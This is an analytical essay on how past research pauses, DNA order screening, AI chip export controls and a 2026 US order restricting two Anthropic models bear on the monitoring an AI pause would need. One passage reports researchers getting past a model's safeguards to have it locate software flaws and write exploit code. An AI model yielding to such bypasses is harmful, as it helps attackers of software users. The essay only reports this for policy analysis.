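The government already knew what most of these scientists were doing, because they had described their work in their grant applications and had to report on it every year, so it did not need informants, searches or new databases. A later audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, shows how this worked for one grant.

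EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, was studying bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016 NIH staff read its annual report and asked whether some of the work fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were very unlikely to cause disease. In July NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but required EcoHealth to stop and report if any of the viruses grew faster than a benchmark, which by 2018 was ten times the growth of the natural strain.

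NIH relied on EcoHealth to tell it if growth exceeded the benchmark. EcoHealth owed NIH a progress report in September 2019, after the pause had ended, but submitted it in August 2021. NIH had not asked for it until July 2021. NIH concluded that the report described growth above the benchmark and that EcoHealth should have disclosed this immediately. EcoHealth disagreed, and said it had already reported the experiment a year earlier. The auditors did not judge the science, and NIH told them it did not believe the experiments were connected with the Covid-19 pandemic. But EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records that NIH wanted from the Wuhan institute, and NIH had no direct relationship with the institute that would let it demand them.

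The pause was therefore one of the least intrusive controls in the historical record. It was also one of the easiest to evade, because a scientist who misdescribed an experiment might never have attracted attention. Closer monitoring could have been limited to inspecting the 21 projects' laboratories, which would have affected perhaps a few hundred people rather than the general public.

The pause also did not bind scientists who worked without federal money, though the government encouraged them to join. Private laboratories still had to register if they held a listed germ such as the SARS virus, but MERS was not on the list. In its draft, the advisory board urged the government to look for ways to oversee the riskiest work regardless of who funded it, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded research.

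The research pause is a limited guide to an AI pause because NIH could stop most of the research by declining to fund it, whereas private investors fund most advanced AI development. To pause AI, a government would need a law that binds companies and a way to check on firms that do not already send it annual reports about their experiments.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 to 1975

An earlier pause did cover privately funded scientists, and it had no official enforcement. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, into DNA that could multiply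 in bacteria. Berg and colleagues conceded that the danger was hypothetical and that waiting would delay worthwhile research.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume research under strict guidelines, which NIH issued the next year. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. According to Imperiale and Casadevall's *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines, and private companies followed them voluntarily. As experience suggested that the dangers were small, NIH relaxed many of the rules.

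Nobody was checking systematically, so "universally observed" means only that no violation became known. Still, the moratorium shows that a research community can stop work without surveillance if the field is small, the wait is short and most members depend on the same funder. The moratorium lasted about seven months. Voluntary restraint would be much harder to sustain during an AI pause of several years, especially among companies that stand to lose customers to a rival.

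### From three viruses to every pathogen

The controls that followed the 2014 pause widened. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that combined the review of potential pandemic viruses with older rules on dual-use biology. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline for the new policy. The White House did not approve one until July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

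The new policy permanently bans federal funding for experiments that would make a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, including helping it spread, resist treatment or overcome immunity, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It also restricts some research abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier rules applied to a limited list of germs, while the new policy depends on what the research could lead to.

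That change means many more scientists must account for their work. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes stronger review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research. Researchers must keep reassessing their projects and report the key people involved, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. An independent board will review projects that might fall under the ban. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years, as the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports.

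Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, was very unsure how it would work in practice and thought it could prove too lax or too strict, according to an article that Huxiu republished. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was intended to discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that those projects could start a pandemic.

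The 2014 definition was narrow enough for officials to identify the projects themselves and write to 18 scientists. A definition based on possible consequences leaves fewer loopholes, but everyone in the field has to consider whether it applies to them. An AI pause would involve the same choice. A limit on computing power would apply to a few companies, while a ban on any research that might make AI more dangerous would require many people to explain what they were working on.

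### How a company screens a DNA order

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can type its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a supplier's website and receive the molecule by post. This makes the suppliers a chokepoint. Someone who lacks access to a virus might otherwise be able to order its parts and assemble them, although that takes considerable skill. Sequence screening checks such an order against a list of dangerous sequences and also checks the customer. It usually works as follows:

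1. The customer submits the sequence, with a name, an address and usually an institution.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of known germs and toxins, and flags anything that resembles a "sequence of concern".
3. The company checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a plausible use for the product.
4. If the software flags the order, a specialist looks at the match. Many flagged sequences are harmless, because dangerous germs share genes with ordinary ones. If the match is real, the company asks about the purpose of the work and the laboratory's safety arrangements, then fills or refuses the order.
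5. The company reports a suspicious order to the authorities, which in the United States means the FBI, and keeps a record. American guidance from 2010 recommended keeping records for eight years.

This resembles the suspicious-transaction reports that chemical sellers file, but DNA companies examine every order in detail before deciding which ones look odd. Their records also reveal much more about the buyer than a receipt for acetone does. For example, a year of DNA orders could show a competitor what drug a company is developing.

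Tests have found large gaps in screening. In one made public in 2024, MIT researchers ordered, with the FBI's approval, disguised pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The material they received was harmless, and no law required the suppliers to refuse the orders. The following year, a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins in ways that screening software often missed. The software's makers issued updates that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions. The team tested only software and made no toxins.

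These results suggest that companies had been collecting information about all their customers without reliably stopping dangerous orders. They do not show how often real attackers get through, since few people have both the intent and the skill. Better software and agreed standards could fix many of the failures in screening without collecting more information about anyone.

### Screening an order without reading it

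Many companies would rather use an outside screening service than maintain their own database, but customers may not want another organisation to see their designs. The screener also has reason to keep its list of dangerous sequences secret, because a complete list, especially one that includes newly discovered sequences, could give an attacker ideas. SecureDNA, a nonprofit whose founders include biologists and cryptographers, offers a free screening service that keeps both the designs and the list secret.

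The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping fragments, converts each into a number by a public rule, and disguises the numbers before sending them anywhere. Separate organisations run "key servers", each holding one share of a secret key. The list of dangerous fragments sits on another server, with every entry already scrambled using the full key.

A small example shows why this works. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose the fragment's number is 3 and the secret key is 7. The key is split between two servers, one holding 3 and the other 4.

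1. The supplier picks a random number, 5, and calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13. It sends 13 to both key servers.
2. One server calculates 13³, which leaves 12. The other calculates 13⁴, which leaves 18. They send these back.
3. The supplier multiplies the answers. 12 × 18 = 216, which leaves 9. This equals 13⁷, so the whole key has now acted on the disguised fragment, although no one had to put the key together.
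4. The supplier removes its own disguise. In this system, raising a number to the 9th power reverses raising it to the 5th, and 9⁹ leaves 2.
5. The supplier sends 2 to the list server. If the fragment is on the list, its scrambled entry is 3⁷ = 2,187, which also leaves 2, and the server reports a match.

The key servers received only 13, and any other fragment could have produced the same value because the supplier chose a new random number. The list server received only 2, which it could not turn back into a fragment without the key. The supplier learned whether its own fragment was on the list and nothing about the other entries. Anyone could find the key by trial and error with numbers this small, so the real system uses enormous ones.

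The system still depends on trust. If the list server's operator colluded with the operators of enough key servers, they could guess at fragments and test whether a customer had ordered them. Even without collusion, the list server's operator can see when the same fragment appears twice. An attacker could try to map the list by submitting huge numbers of fragments, so the operators have to limit how much each supplier may check. Outsiders who cannot see the list must trust its curators to include the right sequences and leave out those of only commercial interest.

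Cryptography also cannot make a dishonest supplier screen its orders, and it cannot prove that the supplier made the same sequence it checked. An ordinary supplier still knows who the customer is and has to read every order to make the DNA. The privacy gain is greatest with benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, because the machine could check a sequence without the design leaving the building in readable form. Some proposals for checking AI chips also use cryptography to confirm compliance while hiding what the chips are computing.

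### The law in 2026

American screening of DNA orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards. RAND's summary of *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government later made screening a condition of funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life sciences grants could buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that followed the rules. Companies had to attest that they screened orders and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The government did not have to inspect the companies, because its grant holders would stop buying from any that didn't comply.

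In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework, which left its status unclear for some time. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a new policy again covers federally funded science but not other buyers. It wants Congress to close the gap. ARI (2025), an AI policy group, had also urged Congress to authorise rules for purchases without federal funding. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for compulsory screening and recordkeeping.

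In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a common screening rule as part of a Biotech Act, arguing that national rules differed or did not exist. The rule would impose screening and reporting duties on sellers of certain high-risk products and of benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) notes that the act was still a proposal in June 2026. In guidance published in October 2024, the United Kingdom asked companies to screen orders and customers, but compliance is voluntary.

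### Objections from companies and on privacy grounds

Companies worry about the cost of screening. Specialists have to review flagged orders, and a customer who dislikes the delay can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would remove this disadvantage, because a company that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* argues that under a voluntary system, each company pays for its own screening while the benefit goes to society as a whole, so even companies that believe in screening have a reason to cut back.

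This is a good answer on cost, but it worsens the privacy problem, because a universal rule would extend screening to every private company and amateur who buys DNA. Compulsory records would cover all of them, although hardly any will ever order anything dangerous. The FBI could also mistake an innocent order for a threat, as it did with Steve Kurtz's bacteria.

Supporters can fairly reply that suppliers already know what they sold and to whom, and that most buyers are institutions. A law could also limit the use of the records to biosecurity, with limits similar to those on the cold medicine log. Cryptographic screening addresses only the concern about outside screeners and doesn't protect the supplier's own files, which an investigator would ask for.

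Benchtop DNA synthesizers could make screening harder, because suppliers will no longer be a chokepoint if thousands of laboratories print their own DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build screening into the machines. That would keep the number of regulated firms small, but it would put the check inside each customer's laboratory.

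### Pauses and screening compared

| | Moratorium, 1974–1975 | Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Ordinary DNA screening | Cryptographic DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom did the authorities watch?** | Nobody | Federally funded scientists working on three kinds of virus | DNA suppliers, which watch all their customers | The same |
| **What did they record?** | Nothing | Research plans, progress reports and letters | Customers' identities, sequences and any follow-up | The same at the supplier; only scrambled fragments and matches at the screener |
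| **What suspicion did they need?** | Not applicable | None, beyond a project that seemed to fit the definition | None to screen; a match or an odd customer for follow-up | The same |
| **Who held the records, and who could reuse them?** | Not applicable | Funding agencies; auditors later examined them | Suppliers; the FBI receives reports of suspicious orders | Suppliers; the screener cannot read orders unless operators collude |
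| **Did the monitoring shrink?** | The guidelines that followed it loosened | No: later reviews covered far more research | No: voluntary checks became a funding condition | Too new to judge |
| **Did the rule achieve its aim?** | Yes: no known violations before the conference | Partly: it produced a policy, two years late | Partly: tests found large gaps | Unknown |

The two pauses needed less monitoring than screening does because they applied to experiments that few people could do or afford. DNA synthesis is cheap and widely available, so screening has to check everyone's orders to find the rare dangerous one. If training advanced AI stays expensive, a pause could at first need little monitoring, like the halt on virus research. If training becomes as cheap as ordering DNA, suppliers of computing power might have to ask all their customers what they intend to do with it.

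## Limits on AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

Training the most advanced AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can design or manufacture. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls on this supply chain to hold back AI development in China. These controls have run long enough to show whom governments monitor when they limit compute, and how people get around the limits. In June 2026 the government also applied export law to two AI models, whose maker did not know which of its users were foreign.

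### Licences and checks on buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports by product, buyer and intended use, much as officials once licensed encryption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The most ambitious step was a rule the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns during training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

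The regulation that repealed it also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy by renting them over the internet from data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) explained that the new rule brings the treatment of remote use closer to the controls on shipping. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far more than the few chips a person might rent.

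To apply the threshold, a data centre must find out where a large customer's ultimate parent company is based. It must also keep checking, because the rule covers later changes in use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that buyers would pass chips on. Sales there to American-owned companies are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Chip factories must check their customers too. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted if the designer lacks approval, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise.

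These checks all concern companies, but an earlier proposal would have reached individuals. In January 2024, according to National Law Review, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American firms that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers and anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer or had substantial control over it. The firms would have collected names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The plan would probably have affected Americans too, because a firm can hardly tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

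### Evidence of smuggling

Restricted chips still reach China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips were being smuggled there, but said Nvidia had complied with the controls. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced chips through university purchases and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of chips to China. Nobody knows the total, so it is hard to judge how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers.

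Investigators have mostly targeted particular shipments. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarises a Reuters report that American authorities hid tracking devices in the packaging of selected orders, and sometimes inside the servers. This is more like following a suspect than mass surveillance. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced that the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report smuggling. The bill would rely on employees and business partners to inform on one another.

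The demand for monitoring has grown as the leaks have come to light. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American controls on methamphetamine ingredients also expanded in response to leaks, and eventually covered people buying cold medicine. Data-centre chips have no comparable household market, so closing the leaks in chip sales has so far meant checking more companies. But the public uses these chips indirectly, through AI services, and a rule about who may use those services could involve checking everyone with an account.

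### What a location check reveals, and about whom

A licence shows where a chip is supposed to go, but not where it is a year later. One proposed remedy is to have the chip report its location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a "ping". A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

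$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply over fibre, and at least 30 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip cannot appear nearer than it is. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another device could answer for it.

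The system can place a chip only within a rough region, not at a street address. A chip that stops responding might be in a smuggler's warehouse or might just be switched off, so CSET recommends physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects the system to help investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

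Under CSET's design for location checks, one organisation would keep a list of where every covered chip was meant to be, even after several resales. A competitor could use such a list to see how fast a chip owner was expanding, which is one reason it matters who keeps it. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers. The list would not need to include anything about the people using AI on those chips.

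The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, points out that the software would not show what models a chip is training or what data it is processing. It adds that companies already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's power consumption and temperature. This argument is persuasive for a system that only pings chips to check their location. But Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, also uses operating data from servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, so a working system may collect more than that.

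The same channel could also acquire new uses. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips found in a forbidden place. That would require further mechanisms on the chip, and it would let regulators control hardware as well as locate it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that even location checks could create security holes in the systems that depend on the chips. This is a prediction, but it is reasonable to take it seriously because export-grade encryption left websites vulnerable for years.

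### The law on location checks at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no American law required chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, which two Republicans introduced in May 2025, could change that for exported chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a way of detecting diverted chips. It could choose location pings, but it could also accept inspections or companies' own attestations. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections should be random rather than "periodic", because a company that expects inspectors can move the evidence.

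The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" that month. Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

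Supporters are now trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version would include it, according to a July report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

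On 30 November, before the vote and three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and it lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia also visits customers' sites after delivery. The company therefore expanded its monitoring before any law required it, while it was under heavy political pressure and depended on the government for export licences.

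### The order of 12 June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

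Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and gave no specific details of the danger. The company cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its older models stayed available.

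| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **8 June** | Anthropic published a privacy policy that provided for identity checks |
| **9 June** | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| **12 June** | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off all users |
| **26 June** | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| **30 June** | The government lifted the order |
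| **1 July** | Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 |
| **8 July** | The privacy policy took effect |

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. According to Anthropic, the government's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

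The motive for the order is also disputed. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether it was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. If the order was partly punishment, it is poor evidence of what limiting AI requires.

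The order was still the closest the United States had come to halting an advanced model, though it stopped people from using the model and did not stop Anthropic from developing others. Anthropic needed no information about users to shut off access completely. To apply the narrower restriction that the government had asked for, it would have had to establish the nationality of everyone with access to a service that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. As with the European rules on explosive ingredients, restricting access for some people would have required more records than ending it for everyone.

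### Anthropic's identity checks

Four days before the order, Anthropic published a policy of asking some users for government identification and a face scan. Many reports connected the policy with the order, but the order cannot have caused it. The confusion is understandable because the policy took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company may ask people to confirm their age or identity "to help keep our services safe and secure". The summary does not mention nationality. The change would have been a poor way to comply with the order because it covers only consumer accounts, not business customers, many of whom employ foreigners. An identity document also does not always establish nationality, since a foreigner can hold an American driving licence.

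Anthropic may have expected stricter rules, possibly including a demand to identify its users. By its own account, it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks before 30 June on the approach behind a 2 June executive order about advanced AI. But no public evidence connects those talks with the identity checks, and a company with a powerful hacking tool has its own reasons to want to know who is using it. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. That requirement also predated the order, and the retained data included much more about users than their names.

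The order did give AI companies a new reason to identify users, because Anthropic had lost its best product for more than two weeks partly because it lacked identifying information about them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular advanced model. It says businesses need to consider whether to check the nationality of people using AI, and suggests finding out which foreign employees and contractors could access the two models, even indirectly through other software. Identity records that a company collects for safety could later help it enforce a nationality rule, which would be function creep, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

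The government lifted the order without publicly requiring nationality checks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners out. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious misuse patterns and advance copies of its threat reports. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. A list of approved customers involves far fewer people than a nationality check on the public, but it lets officials influence who can use a product before any law sets the criteria.

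### Chip controls and the June order compared

| | Chip export controls | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom did the authorities watch?** | Chip companies, data centres and their large corporate customers | Anthropic; full compliance without a shutdown would have meant checking every user |
| **What did they record?** | Buyers, uses, destinations and company ownership; for some chips, location | No new records on users that anyone has made public |
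| **What suspicion did they need?** | None for licences and routine checks; hidden trackers went into selected shipments | None about any user, since being foreign was enough |
| **Who held the records, and who could reuse them?** | Companies and BIS; location records could also support other controls | Anthropic held its existing user data; it promised to share misuse patterns with officials |
| **Did the monitoring shrink?** | No, although the government dropped the worldwide licensing plan | The order ended after 18 days; the promises to the government continued |
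| **Did the rule achieve its aim?** | Partly at best: smuggling continues on an unknown scale | Foreigners lost access, but so did everyone else; the benefit to security is disputed |

The chip controls have not required surveillance of the public, but they have not stopped smuggling. Whether an AI pause could work despite similar smuggling would depend on how many chips a dangerous system needs, just as the importance of a small breach of the chemical weapons ban depends on how much material a weapon needs.

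### Calls to slow down, and the White House accord

None of these rules was meant to slow AI development in the United States. In a July 2026 letter, employees of AI companies called for a slowdown. The letter put nobody under surveillance. The development they wanted to slow takes place inside companies, so any checks would most obviously target the companies and their staff.

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed checking AI companies by placing outside evaluators inside them. Leaders of other laboratories supported a slowdown. The evaluators could hardly avoid watching employees as well as companies, because particular people write the research plans, code and internal messages. International inspectors normally leave a chemical plant within a day. An evaluator who stays at a laboratory would learn far more about its staff and trade secrets, but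 would not need to know who uses its products. Rules on what evaluators may copy, and with whom they may share it, would therefore matter a good deal to employees.

President Trump and David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, rejected the calls to slow down. On 29 September the president and the companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that do not include a pause. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

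The accord's audits target the companies and do not call for monitoring the public. How closely they will involve employees depends on what the auditors ask to see. An auditor who reviews written procedures needs little personal information, but one who checks whether staff followed them may need to see access logs and messages. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for those standards.

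## The argument that an AI pause needs a surveillance state

The limits on AI since 2022 have mostly led to monitoring of companies. Critics of a pause argue that the monitoring could not stop there for long. Few of them set out every step, but together they make this argument:

1. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government cannot restrict their dangerous uses without restricting harmless ones too.
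2. The computing needed to build an AI system of a given ability falls over time.
3. A lasting ban must therefore cover ever smaller users.
4. Enforcing it against small users means monitoring ordinary people everywhere.
5. Governments would abuse the powers this requires, or never give them up.

Matthew Barnett made most of this argument in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He tentatively concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state". Nora Belrose relied on Barnett when she warned that year of permanent global tyranny. She also argued for the second premise, on the grounds that a pause gets harder to enforce as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller. The fifth premise does not depend entirely on the others, because monitoring only the largest data centres would also give governments a power they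 could abuse.

### General-purpose chips

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard compared AI models to computers and pens, which nobody can design so that they never cause harm. He wanted governments to regulate risky applications of AI but not its development. A computing expert who had advised the US government on chip export controls took a similar view of the hardware after spending months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous computations while protecting the privacy of nearly all other users. The expert concluded that there was probably no such way, but still thought some export controls and customer checks were justifiable.

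Howard also pointed out that developers trained AI on the same kind of graphics processors used for computer games. That is less of a problem now that leading developers use specialised chips. In the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop cannot contain one. Linking many small chips works badly because they have little memory and exchange data slowly. The largest successful training run spread across several sites reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used AI chips.

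The first premise therefore correctly describes what the chips can do, but few private individuals own the powerful ones. Officials could enforce a limit on how many chips someone may keep together without judging each computation. The limit would still prevent some harmless work, but it would hurt science and business more than privacy.

Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal he had worked on. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together, so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Alexander compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require the same of factories and pharmacies. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about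 the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying its regulation is.

The comparison is persuasive for factories and wholesalers. But Astral Codex Ten also mentions that pharmacies enter each sale of these medicines in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the medicine rules record ordinary people, much as the log of cold medicine sales does. Plan A's rules on owning chips don't require a similar record of ordinary people's purchases, although its monitoring of data centres raises a separate privacy problem.

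### Where the uranium analogy holds and where it fails

Supporters of chip controls often compare advanced chips with uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The two technologies compare as follows:

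| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | Few enrichment plants | Few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| **Visibility** | Plants are large and hard to disguise | Large data centres need a lot of power, but a few dozen chips fit in a room |
| **Lawful uses** | Mainly electricity | Science, business, entertainment and much else |
| **Resale** | Few lawful buyers outside the nuclear industry | Companies resell chips and rent them out over the internet |
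| **Know-how** | Better enrichment methods could shrink a plant | Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed |
| **Copying** | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it |

The analogy is strongest for production and large sites. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, notes that the supply of advanced chips depends heavily on a few companies, including ASML, which makes the manufacturing equipment, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Inspectors could start with these companies and their largest customers, as nuclear inspectors start with enrichment plants.

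It is weaker on general use. The former government adviser argued that officials can control uranium without watching anyone who uses electricity, whereas AI chips are themselves the general-purpose product. One could answer that the public only buys a data centre's output, as it does a power station's, but a data centre also handles its customers' private information. An inspector who checks what it is computing might see what people have typed into it.

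Resale causes a more practical problem, as the smuggling of chips to China shows. New know-how can also weaken both kinds of control. Nick Bostrom (2019), a philosopher, advised against research on enriching uranium with lasers because it could allow a smaller plant to produce bomb material. AI algorithms have improved much faster than enrichment technology.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. They point out that the core techniques are well known and that rivals can match the leading models within months. Their argument understates how much the leading models depend on chips that few factories can make. It is stronger against attempts to contain a model that already exists. Once a model's weights are public, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP,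 and inspecting chip factories would not get them back.

### How fast the threshold would fall

One of the two trends behind the second premise is the falling price of computation, which has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, according to Barnett. If a worldwide ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel the increase.

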